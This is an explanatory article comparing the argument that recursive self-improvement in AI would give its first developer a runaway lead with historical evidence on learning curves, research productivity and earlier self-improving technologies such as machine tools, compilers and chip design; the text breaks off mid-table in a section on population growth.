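# Recursive self-improvement and earlier technological innovation: the shape of the learning curve and the first mover's lead

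## The claim that a self-improving AI would leave rivals behind

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing some or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. With earlier technologies, people did this work, and in most industries each gain took them more effort than the last. Rivals often caught up with whoever came first. Many writers argue that self-improving AI would break this pattern because its progress would speed up, and the first developer to have it would pull away from everyone else.

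The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the version people still quote, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

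Good's intelligence explosion leaves *man* far behind. There is no second machine or competing laboratory in the passage, and it gives no reason why a laboratory a year behind could not have its own explosion a year later.

Later writers added the claim that rivals would be left behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord writes that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He lists this danger among several, in a single sentence, and spends most of the paper on the mathematics of the speed-up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar claim in a May 2026 statement quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026). The company said that once the best models help to build their successors,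 an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

### Self-improvement as a matter of degree

Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Ord uses it much more widely, for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or soon fizzle out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a loose enough definition would cover nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity. Still, the wide sense is better for a comparison with history, because it makes self-improvement a matter of degree and leaves open whether it produces large or lasting gains.

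AI already does much of the work of AI research. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research describe six levels of automation, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4, the AI leads. Anthropic rates more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but no part that Anthropic measured has reached full autonomy. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, though that figure measures time worked rather than output.

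An average can hide large differences between research tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, reports its developers' ratings of how far AI could carry out each part of their project, on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm reached only level 2, with no individual rating above level 3 for either. Anthropic finds a similar gap in Claude, which matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing which goals to pursue.

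### Growth rates, doubling times and two kinds of lead

A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises over a period. If a score goes from 100 to 110 in a year, it grew by 10%. The doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. It is a little over seven years at 10% a year and one year at 100% a year. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, and anything that grows at a constant rate appears as a straight line.

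Accelerating growth curves upward even on a logarithmic scale, because the percentage growth rate itself rises. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Starting from 100, it would reach 110, 132 and about 172, compared with 110, 121 and 133 at a steady 10%. A real example is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI systems can reliably complete. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and more recently doubled every four, so its yearly growth rose from roughly 3.3 times to 8 times.

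Whether growth looks steady or explosive also depends on what one measures. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of players' strength, have risen at a roughly constant pace for years. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, as Ord explains, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between two kinds of lead. A *time lead* is how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A *capability lead* is how many times more capable the leader is at the same moment, on a stated measure. Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path exactly six months late, so that the time lead is always six months. The leader is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every twelve months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three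 months.

As long as the growth rate stays constant, so does the ratio between the leader and its rival. If they have 141 and 100 points this year and 282 and 200 the next, the gap in points has doubled, but the leader is still 41% ahead.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for a runaway leader runs like this.

1. Earlier technologies took ever more human effort for each further gain.
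2. A self-improving AI supplies its own research labour.
3. That loop is strong enough to raise the growth rate of AI capability.
4. A rising growth rate turns a fixed time lead into a growing capability lead.
5. Rivals cannot close the gap by copying, buying or stealing what the leader has.

Good's paragraph contains premise 2, and its word "unquestionably" contains premise 3. Ord's sentence about the rival a few months behind is premise 4. Premise 5 often goes unstated.

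The premise about **earlier technologies** supports the contrast with history, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. If steel or computer chips had become easier to improve with every step, so that a constant number of engineers made faster and faster progress, AI could still accelerate and its first developer could still win. AI would then be following a familiar pattern, and what happened to the first movers in steel and chips would be a direct guide to what happens next. The premise may also weaken the forecast. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing quantity of research effort. If that is true of research in general, it applies to AI research too, so the better the evidence that earlier technologies were different, the more resistance the AI loop may have to overcome.

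Self-improvement changes the supply of **research labour**. An older industry that wanted twice the researchers had to find, train and pay twice as many people. An AI researcher is a program, and halving the computing power it needs allows twice as many copies to run on the same chips. Each gain in efficiency therefore enlarges the workforce that looks for the next gain. If people still have to do some necessary part of the work, AI is a very good research tool, but the pace ends up depending on the human part. This has happened in a mild form at Anthropic, where AI began to produce code so quickly that human review became the bottleneck. Progress under those conditions could be several times faster than before, and could keep accelerating for as long as AI takes over more tasks. Once only the human part remained, progress could not keep accelerating unless the developer hired more people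 or found a way to do without them.

Full automation would still not guarantee a rising growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for an explosion. Better AI finds improvements faster, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If the AI gets better faster than the problems get harder, the growth rate keeps rising without more people or chips. If the two effects exactly balance, growth stays exponential. If the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better, progress slows even with full automation. For example, a system that improves itself by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time, never becomes more than about 21% better than it was at the start. Without acceleration, the reason to expect a six-month lead to be worth more next year than it is today also disappears.

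If a developer's time lead stays fixed while progress speeds up, its capability lead grows, almost as a matter of arithmetic. When the doubling time falls from twelve months to three, a six-month lead goes from a 1.4-fold advantage in capability to a fourfold one. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude that fairly small gaps in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in effective capabilities. But the follower may not stay six months behind. If the time lead shrank to six weeks over the same period, the ratio would still be 1.4, and the two developers would be as far apart in capability as before, despite the dramatic acceleration. A growing lead also wouldn't last if capability reached a ceiling, because a follower on the same path would reach the same ceiling a little later.

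That leaves **diffusion**, the spread of a technology to others by publication, sale, copying, hiring or theft. If diffusion is fast, followers soon get the leader's advances, and nobody stays ahead for long even if everything above is true. A company that steals the design of a jet engine still needs engineers to improve it. But if the AI is itself the research workforce, as in premise 2, whoever copies the AI also gets the workforce, though they would still need chips to run it on.

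### Acceleration without a winner, and a winner without acceleration

Discussions of the intelligence explosion tend to conflate two predictions, that AI progress will speed up and that one developer will end up ahead of the others, though neither implies the other.

Several developers could accelerate at the same time if they started within weeks of each other, or if the leader sold access to its system and so sped up its customers' research as well as its own. Good's argument would then be entirely correct, but no developer would leave the others behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restates Good's idea as a question about growth from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence, and discusses in a separate section whether an explosion would be local or distributed.

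A single winner can emerge without any acceleration in growth. If two developers start level, and one's capability grows by a constant 60% a year while the other's grows by a constant 40%, the faster one will be 3.8 times as capable after ten years. The ratio will keep rising for as long as the difference in rates lasts. A company could also end up alone because its rivals ran out of money, or because it held the only supply of something they all needed. A lasting lead is therefore not evidence of an accelerating loop. Nor does finding such a loop at one developer reveal much about who else will have one.

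If all five premises hold, the leader has a growing capability lead on some measure. A *decisive advantage* is a lead so large that rivals can no longer restore the balance (the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage"). Whether a capability lead is decisive depends on what the capability is good for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so a developer could be a hundred times better than its nearest rival at making AI more efficient but have a much smaller lead in anything customers would pay for.

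## How earlier technologies improved over time

The first of the five premises is that earlier technologies took ever more human effort for each further gain. Learning curves are the usual evidence for this, but the same technology can appear to slow down or improve steadily depending on whether the horizontal axis shows time, research effort or experience (usually the number of units made so far). Solar panels and memory chips improved less with each extra unit made, yet their costs fell by roughly the same percentage every year.

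### Cost against output: Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published evidence that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as the total number built went up. Cost fell by about the same percentage each time that total doubled. In its modern form, Wright's law is

C(x) = C₁ × x⁻ᵇ

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b sets how steeply the cost falls.

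If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2⁻ᵇ equals 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The second unit costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth 64%, and the thousandth about 10.8%, a fall of 89%. The next thousand units cut the cost by only another 20%, to 8.7% of the original, and the 20% cut after that takes two thousand more. Returns to experience therefore diminish from the first unit, because each doubling brings the same percentage gain but needs twice as many units as the doubling before.

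Wright's own claim was narrower than the law now named after him. His curve gave the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. The distinction matters little for a long production run, because the average cost and the cost of the latest plane then fall by the same percentage each time total output doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright also considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) notes that he was careful not to call the result a learning curve, and that he offered three possible explanations for it.

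Later researchers applied the formula to whole industries, including ones whose designs kept changing. They often use cumulative output as a stand-in for all the effort people have put into a technology. This measure is rough, since a factory can make a million more units without anyone doing any research.

### Cost against time: Moore's law and Sahal's result

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

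C(t) = C₀ × e⁻ᵐᵗ

Here C₀ is the initial cost, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. The formula includes time but not output or research.

Wright's law and Moore's law look like rival theories, but both can be true at once. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, credit the explanation to an earlier researcher, Sahal. Suppose cumulative output itself grows exponentially, at rate g, from a starting amount A:

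x = A × eᵍᵗ

Putting this into Wright's law gives

C = C₁ × (A × eᵍᵗ)⁻ᵇ = (C₁ × A⁻ᵇ) × e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ

The part in brackets doesn't change over time, so the cost falls exponentially at the constant rate bg, which is Moore's law with m = bg.

In the 20% example, suppose cumulative output doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year, for as long as output keeps growing that fast. Each additional unit still lowers the cost by less than the one before. If the industry has made 1,000 units by some date, the next 20% cut takes another 1,000 units, and the same cut ten years later takes 32,000. A graph of cost against time doesn't show these diminishing returns, because the industry makes the extra units in the same two years.

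Under Wright's law, the curve of costs over time depends on the pattern of output. A factory that makes exactly 1,000 units every year cuts its costs by 20% in the second year, but the next 20% cut takes two more years and the one after that takes four. If each doubling of cumulative output instead took less time than the last, costs would fall at an accelerating rate, even though producers still learned less from each unit than from the one before. A steady trend over time is therefore compatible with the first premise, and may even depend on rapidly growing effort, as Cunningham and colleagues observe about semiconductor research.

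### How steady the trends have been

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, in which they fitted each law to the data available up to a past year, forecast costs in later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible pair of years gave 37,745 forecast errors.

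Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew at nearly the same pace under every formula. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 a year. For example, a forecast based on data through 2009 put the cost of home solar electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (typical error range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11 cents).

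Sahal's result explains the near-tie. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every industry, and the measured values of b were close to m divided by g, as the derivation requires. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction. This similarity makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Making more units may have lowered costs, or costs may have fallen for other reasons and led people to buy more. A formula based only on yearly output, as a measure of economies of scale, predicted less accurately over short periods but was not dramatically worse overall.

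In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how far a simple extrapolation of past progress can be trusted. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks don't fade, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year.

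They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each from the previous five yearly changes in cost. If τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of yearly changes used, the model implies that the squared error should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from misestimating the drift, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Actual forecast errors grew with time roughly as the formula implies. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicted, but Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that a good year tends to be followed by another.

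The technologies had very different speeds. Converted into percentages, some of the average rates were:

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | about 35 years |

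Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the history they used from 4 yearly changes to 16. If rates of progress had been rising, the older data would have been misleading, and forecasts from a longer history would have tended to be worse. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, where they had less data, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. So a constant percentage rate described the progress of most of these technologies well over a decade or two.

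Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may hold only as an approximation over 50 years or less, citing studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over long periods. Many of their own data series had just 15 or 20 yearly observations, too few to reveal a slow acceleration.

The sample also leaves out technologies that didn't get cheaper, such as petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which were among the 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation, and nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive over the period they examined. The price of solar modules, by contrast, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Steady exponential progress was common among technologies that improved, but not all technologies did.

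### S-curves and the technologies that replace one another

Under both Wright's law and Moore's law, costs keep falling indefinitely. Real technologies often have limits, and when they do, their performance tends to follow an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off.

In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the remaining room below the ceiling. A technology that starts at 40% growth a year slows to about 20% when it is halfway to its ceiling and 4% when it is nine-tenths of the way there. The percentage rate falls the whole time, but the steep middle can look like acceleration because the *absolute* gain per year rises until the halfway point. While a technology is still far below its ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

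A series of S-curves can produce a long exponential trend. If a new technology takes over every ten years, with a ceiling ten times as high as its predecessor's, each one levels off, but the best performance available rises tenfold per decade, an average of 26% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the record looks like a straight line with ripples. The line stays straight only if successors keep arriving at the same interval and with the same advantage. If the intervals shrink, the growth rate rises, and if no successor arrives, performance levels off at the last technology's ceiling.

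The speed of crossing the Atlantic rose less steadily. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group extended until 2020, lists the fastest ways to carry a military payload across. Columbus's second voyage averaged 5.8 knots in 1493, and the steamship *Oregon* reached 18.6 knots in 1884, so ships took nearly four centuries to triple their speed. A converted bomber made the first non-stop flight in 1919 at 106 knots. The Lockheed Constellation reached 288 knots in 1945, and the Soviet R-7 missile reached about 10,000 knots in 1957.

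Aircraft had been getting faster for years before they set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that the Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the best ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to make the crossing. By the time planes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the ships. Gradual progress in a new technology therefore produced a sudden leap in the record, and someone who had followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted it.

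### Abrupt jumps in past progress

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends to learn how likely AI was to make one. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. If the past trend was exponential, the researchers extended an exponential curve instead of a straight line. They then judged by eye whether each jump was clearly off the trend or whether the earlier data were too patchy to tell.

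They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, spread over 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of these were of a century or more. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was clearly off the trend. Two were the first working telegraph cables across the Atlantic. Another was the atomic bomb. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On average, clear jumps of more than a century accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

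These counts overstate how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain them. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more. Those 18 included both AI trends in the survey, the ratings of chess programs and accuracy at recognising images. Image recognition did not jump that far when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition in 2012, though there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

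Faster growth often followed a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The brightest artificial light became about half a percent brighter each year until around 1943, and then an average of 90% brighter each year for 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs further checking.

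Some jumps were also followed by long periods without further progress. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, starting with the Pyramid of Djoser, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

In most of the cases where growth did pick up, it seems to have moved from one rate to a higher one, but the survey contains one odd example where the rate kept rising. The size of the British navy's largest sailing warships roughly followed a *hyperbola*, a curve whose growth rate climbs so quickly that the curve reaches infinity on a particular date, here in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a steamship roughly five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship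 for another forty years. Grace wonders whether whatever drove the trend had pushed shipbuilders into a new constraint.

### The falling cost of AI

AI is now getting cheaper much faster than any of these technologies did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. At each date, Epoch used the cheapest model that could reach the score and counted the full cost of the answer. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, 725 times cheaper.

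*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, from the Portuguese technology site Pplware, gives the yearly rates that Epoch used for comparison. The last two columns show the same rates in other ways.

| Technology | Period | How many times cheaper each year | Fall per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI at a given test score | since 2023 | 13 | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 46% | 14 months |
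| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 34% | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 14% | 4.7 years |
| Household electricity (US) | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 5% | 14 years |

Roodman and Bye describe the cost of AI as falling four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing and six times faster than the cost of computing. They are comparing logarithmic rates, which means the cost of AI halves about four times in the time the cost of sequencing takes to halve once.

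The comparison is rough. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to useful work, and developers can train models to do well on the tests. The calculation also assumes that customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears, which few do. The periods differ too. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, while AI has only about three years of detailed data.

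Other estimates for AI also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one in which the price per token (a chunk of text that a model processes) fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold on a harder set. Even a 3-fold yearly fall would be faster than that of any older technology in Epoch's table.

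One fall can be faster than another without accelerating. Tom's Hardware confuses the two when it describes this fall as "accelerating" at four times the pace of DNA sequencing. Epoch's coarser evidence suggests a steady rate of about 13-fold a year since OpenAI put GPT-3 on general sale in November 2021, which would be a steep straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The price of any given level of performance falls more slowly over time. When a model first reaches a new score, the price of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for something new, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Part of the early drop may therefore reflect shrinking profit margins rather than more efficient AI.

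## Why earlier technologies that improved themselves did not run away

Moore's law describes how quickly chips improved, but not how many people it took to improve them. That number matters for the premise that earlier technologies took ever more human effort for each further gain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) estimated that number for chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

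*Research productivity* is a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a field improves by 10% a year with 100 researchers, and still by 10% a year with 200 a decade later, its research productivity has halved. Constant research productivity is a strict standard, because the same number of researchers must keep up the same percentage growth indefinitely. A field in which they add the same absolute amount every year doesn't meet it.

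Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average earnings of a graduate, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. They use this figure instead of a headcount because laboratories also spend money on equipment.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind that progress rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. The exact figure depends on which spending one includes, because companies like IBM and Samsung do many kinds of research, but even the most cautious estimate gives an eightfold fall.

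Other fields show a similar pattern:

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Time for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 years |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 21 years |
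| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 years |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 years |

The crop figures cover research into better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity falls less, and for cotton it rises by 1.3% a year. The years of life saved per cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. So research in some fields may get easier for a while before it gets harder.

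The figures for the whole economy show one of the largest declines in productivity, even though they include new fields. Inventing new fields, as when electricity took over from steam and chips opened up possibilities that neither had, has therefore not made up for declining productivity within each field.

### Disputes about the measurement

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that dividing this year's growth by this year's number of researchers ignores the delay between research and results. A new wheat variety can take years to reach farms and then raises yields for years more. Ignoring this delay could distort the crop figures, because research spending rose unevenly. It matters less where research effort grew at a steady rate, because a fixed delay then doesn't change the yearly decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues applied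 a five-year delay to chip manufacturing in the online appendix to their published article, and research productivity still fell by more than 4% a year.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It tracked patenting by every US firm over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending has been rising. Patents were still associated with higher productivity at the firms that held them, but firms grew less than before after accounting for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

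The figure for the whole economy may partly reflect problems in getting inventions into use. A patent is also an uncertain unit of progress, since it may cover anything from a trivial change to a new industry. Transistors per chip is a physical measure, so neither issue affects the finding that each doubling took far more research in 2014 than in 1971.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had worked out the theory two decades earlier. Growth models of the time implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster. Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s, and growth hadn't sped up at all. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model that fits this history. In the notation that later writers use,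 its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. At 0.75, for example, twice as many people make only 1.7 times as much progress.
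- β (beta) measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, each advance raises the bottom of the fraction while the top stays the same, so percentage growth falls. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If β is zero, the same number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, and if β is negative, percentage growth rises over time.

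To keep growth steady when β is positive, the number of researchers has to keep rising, and

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

Bloom and colleagues also use this to estimate β, setting λ to 1 and dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the technology's yearly growth. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35% (a doubling every two years, compounded continuously), so β is 0.2. For the US economy β is more than 3, and for corn it is about 7.

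Chips had the lowest β in the study, even though their research productivity fell quickly. It fell quickly because the industry hired researchers so fast and improved its chips so much. Comparisons of β between fields are only rough, since they depend on the choice of measure. If one measured chips by the square root of the number of transistors, the growth rate would halve and β would double, but β would still be positive.

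Even a β of 0.2 makes a large difference over several decades. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 workforce, the equation with λ at 1 implies that transistors per chip would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with about three millionfold if they doubled every two years. By then, a doubling would have taken roughly eight years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers another explanation of the same history, in which ideas don't get harder to find and growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Each doubling of the workforce then adds the same amount to the growth rate. An industry could hire many more people and speed up only a little, but it could also have kept its old workforce and continued to grow at a constant rate. The historical record doesn't easily distinguish this explanation from the one in which ideas get harder to find,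 because research effort rose greatly as these technologies advanced. It is therefore uncertain how much progress would have slowed without the extra effort.

### Machines that helped to make better machines

The second premise is that a self-improving AI would do the research needed to improve itself. Many older technologies also helped to improve themselves, but they took over work other than research.

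**Machine tools** are the oldest of the standard examples. Around 1800, the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a long, accurate screw guided the cutting edge. Such a lathe could cut other accurate screws, including the guide screw for the next lathe, and machine tools have made parts for machine tools ever since. They took over nearly all the physical work of cutting metal. After engineers at MIT demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952, machines also took over much of the skilled work of guiding the cut, but people still did essentially all the inventing. A lathe also passes its errors on to the screws it cuts, so each gain in accuracy required someone to measure the errors and work out how to correct them.

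A **compiler** translates a program from a language that people can read into instructions that a computer can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand, and IBM credits its Fortran language, released in 1957, with cutting the number of statements they had to write by a factor of 20. Many compilers can also translate their own source code. Suppose a programmer adds a technique that makes translated programs run 10% faster:

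1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The resulting compiler can apply the technique to other programs but doesn't itself run any faster.
2. This new compiler translates the same source code again and produces a version of itself that runs 10% faster.
3. The faster version translates the source code once more and produces an exact copy of itself.

GCC, a widely used compiler, can compile its own source code. Its developers check for errors by repeating this process and making sure that the last two versions match. The compiler does all of the translating, but people write the source code, so the gains stop after one round and any further improvement has to come from people.

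**Chip design** has gone much further. In 1971, Intel's staff drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, by hand. The largest chips now have more than 100 billion, and software does almost all the detailed work of turning a description of a circuit into a layout. Faster chips run that software faster, but *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that this hasn't led to runaway improvement, and that the manufacturing process limits what chips can do. Engineers still decided what to build, did much of the checking and improved the manufacturing. The industry's research effort rose 18-fold over the decades when software took over the drawing.

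The American engineer **Douglas Engelbart**, who invented the computer mouse, set out to create a self-improving research team. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed giving new computer tools first to the people who developed such tools, so that each improvement would help them make the next. He later called this strategy bootstrapping. His group at the Stanford Research Institute built a system with linked documents and shared editing, used it for their own work, and demonstrated it in San Francisco in 1968. The system took over much of the filing, searching and editing, but people still had to think of the next tool and write the software for it. Other laboratories and companies later built on many of the group's ideas. The group lost much of its funding in the 1970s, and several members left for Xerox's research centre.

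Partial automation can still help a lot. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* estimates that automating half of the tasks in a research project is loosely equivalent to doubling the staff, and automating 90% to multiplying it by ten. In general, if machines do a share s of the work at negligible cost, and people move to the remaining tasks, the same staff can do 1 / (1 − s) times as much.

In Jones's equation, going from no automation to 90% increases L tenfold, once. If λ is 1, growth is ten times as fast at first, then slows as technology advances. How long the benefit lasts depends on β. With the value for the whole US economy, growth is back to its old rate by the time technology has doubled, while with the value for chips, that takes a 100,000-fold improvement. A partial loop can therefore produce a very long period of faster progress, but the growth rate would keep rising only if machines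 took over an ever larger share of the work or their output paid for more researchers.

Companies have always tried to use the profits from earlier research to pay for more researchers. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The firm pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves it $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The firm makes progress, but the savings are far too small to fund another such improvement.

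### When more ideas meant more people

Over the very long run, however, better technology did increase the number of people who could invent, and growth did accelerate. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this with two assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. The second is that technology limited population for most of history. When people found better ways to produce food, more of them survived, and the population grew until incomes fell back to their old level. The larger population then produced inventions faster.

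In Kremer's simplest model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Twice as many people grow in number twice as fast, which is much faster than exponential growth. The record fits this prediction surprisingly well:

| Period | Average growth in world population per year |
|---|---:|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.07% |
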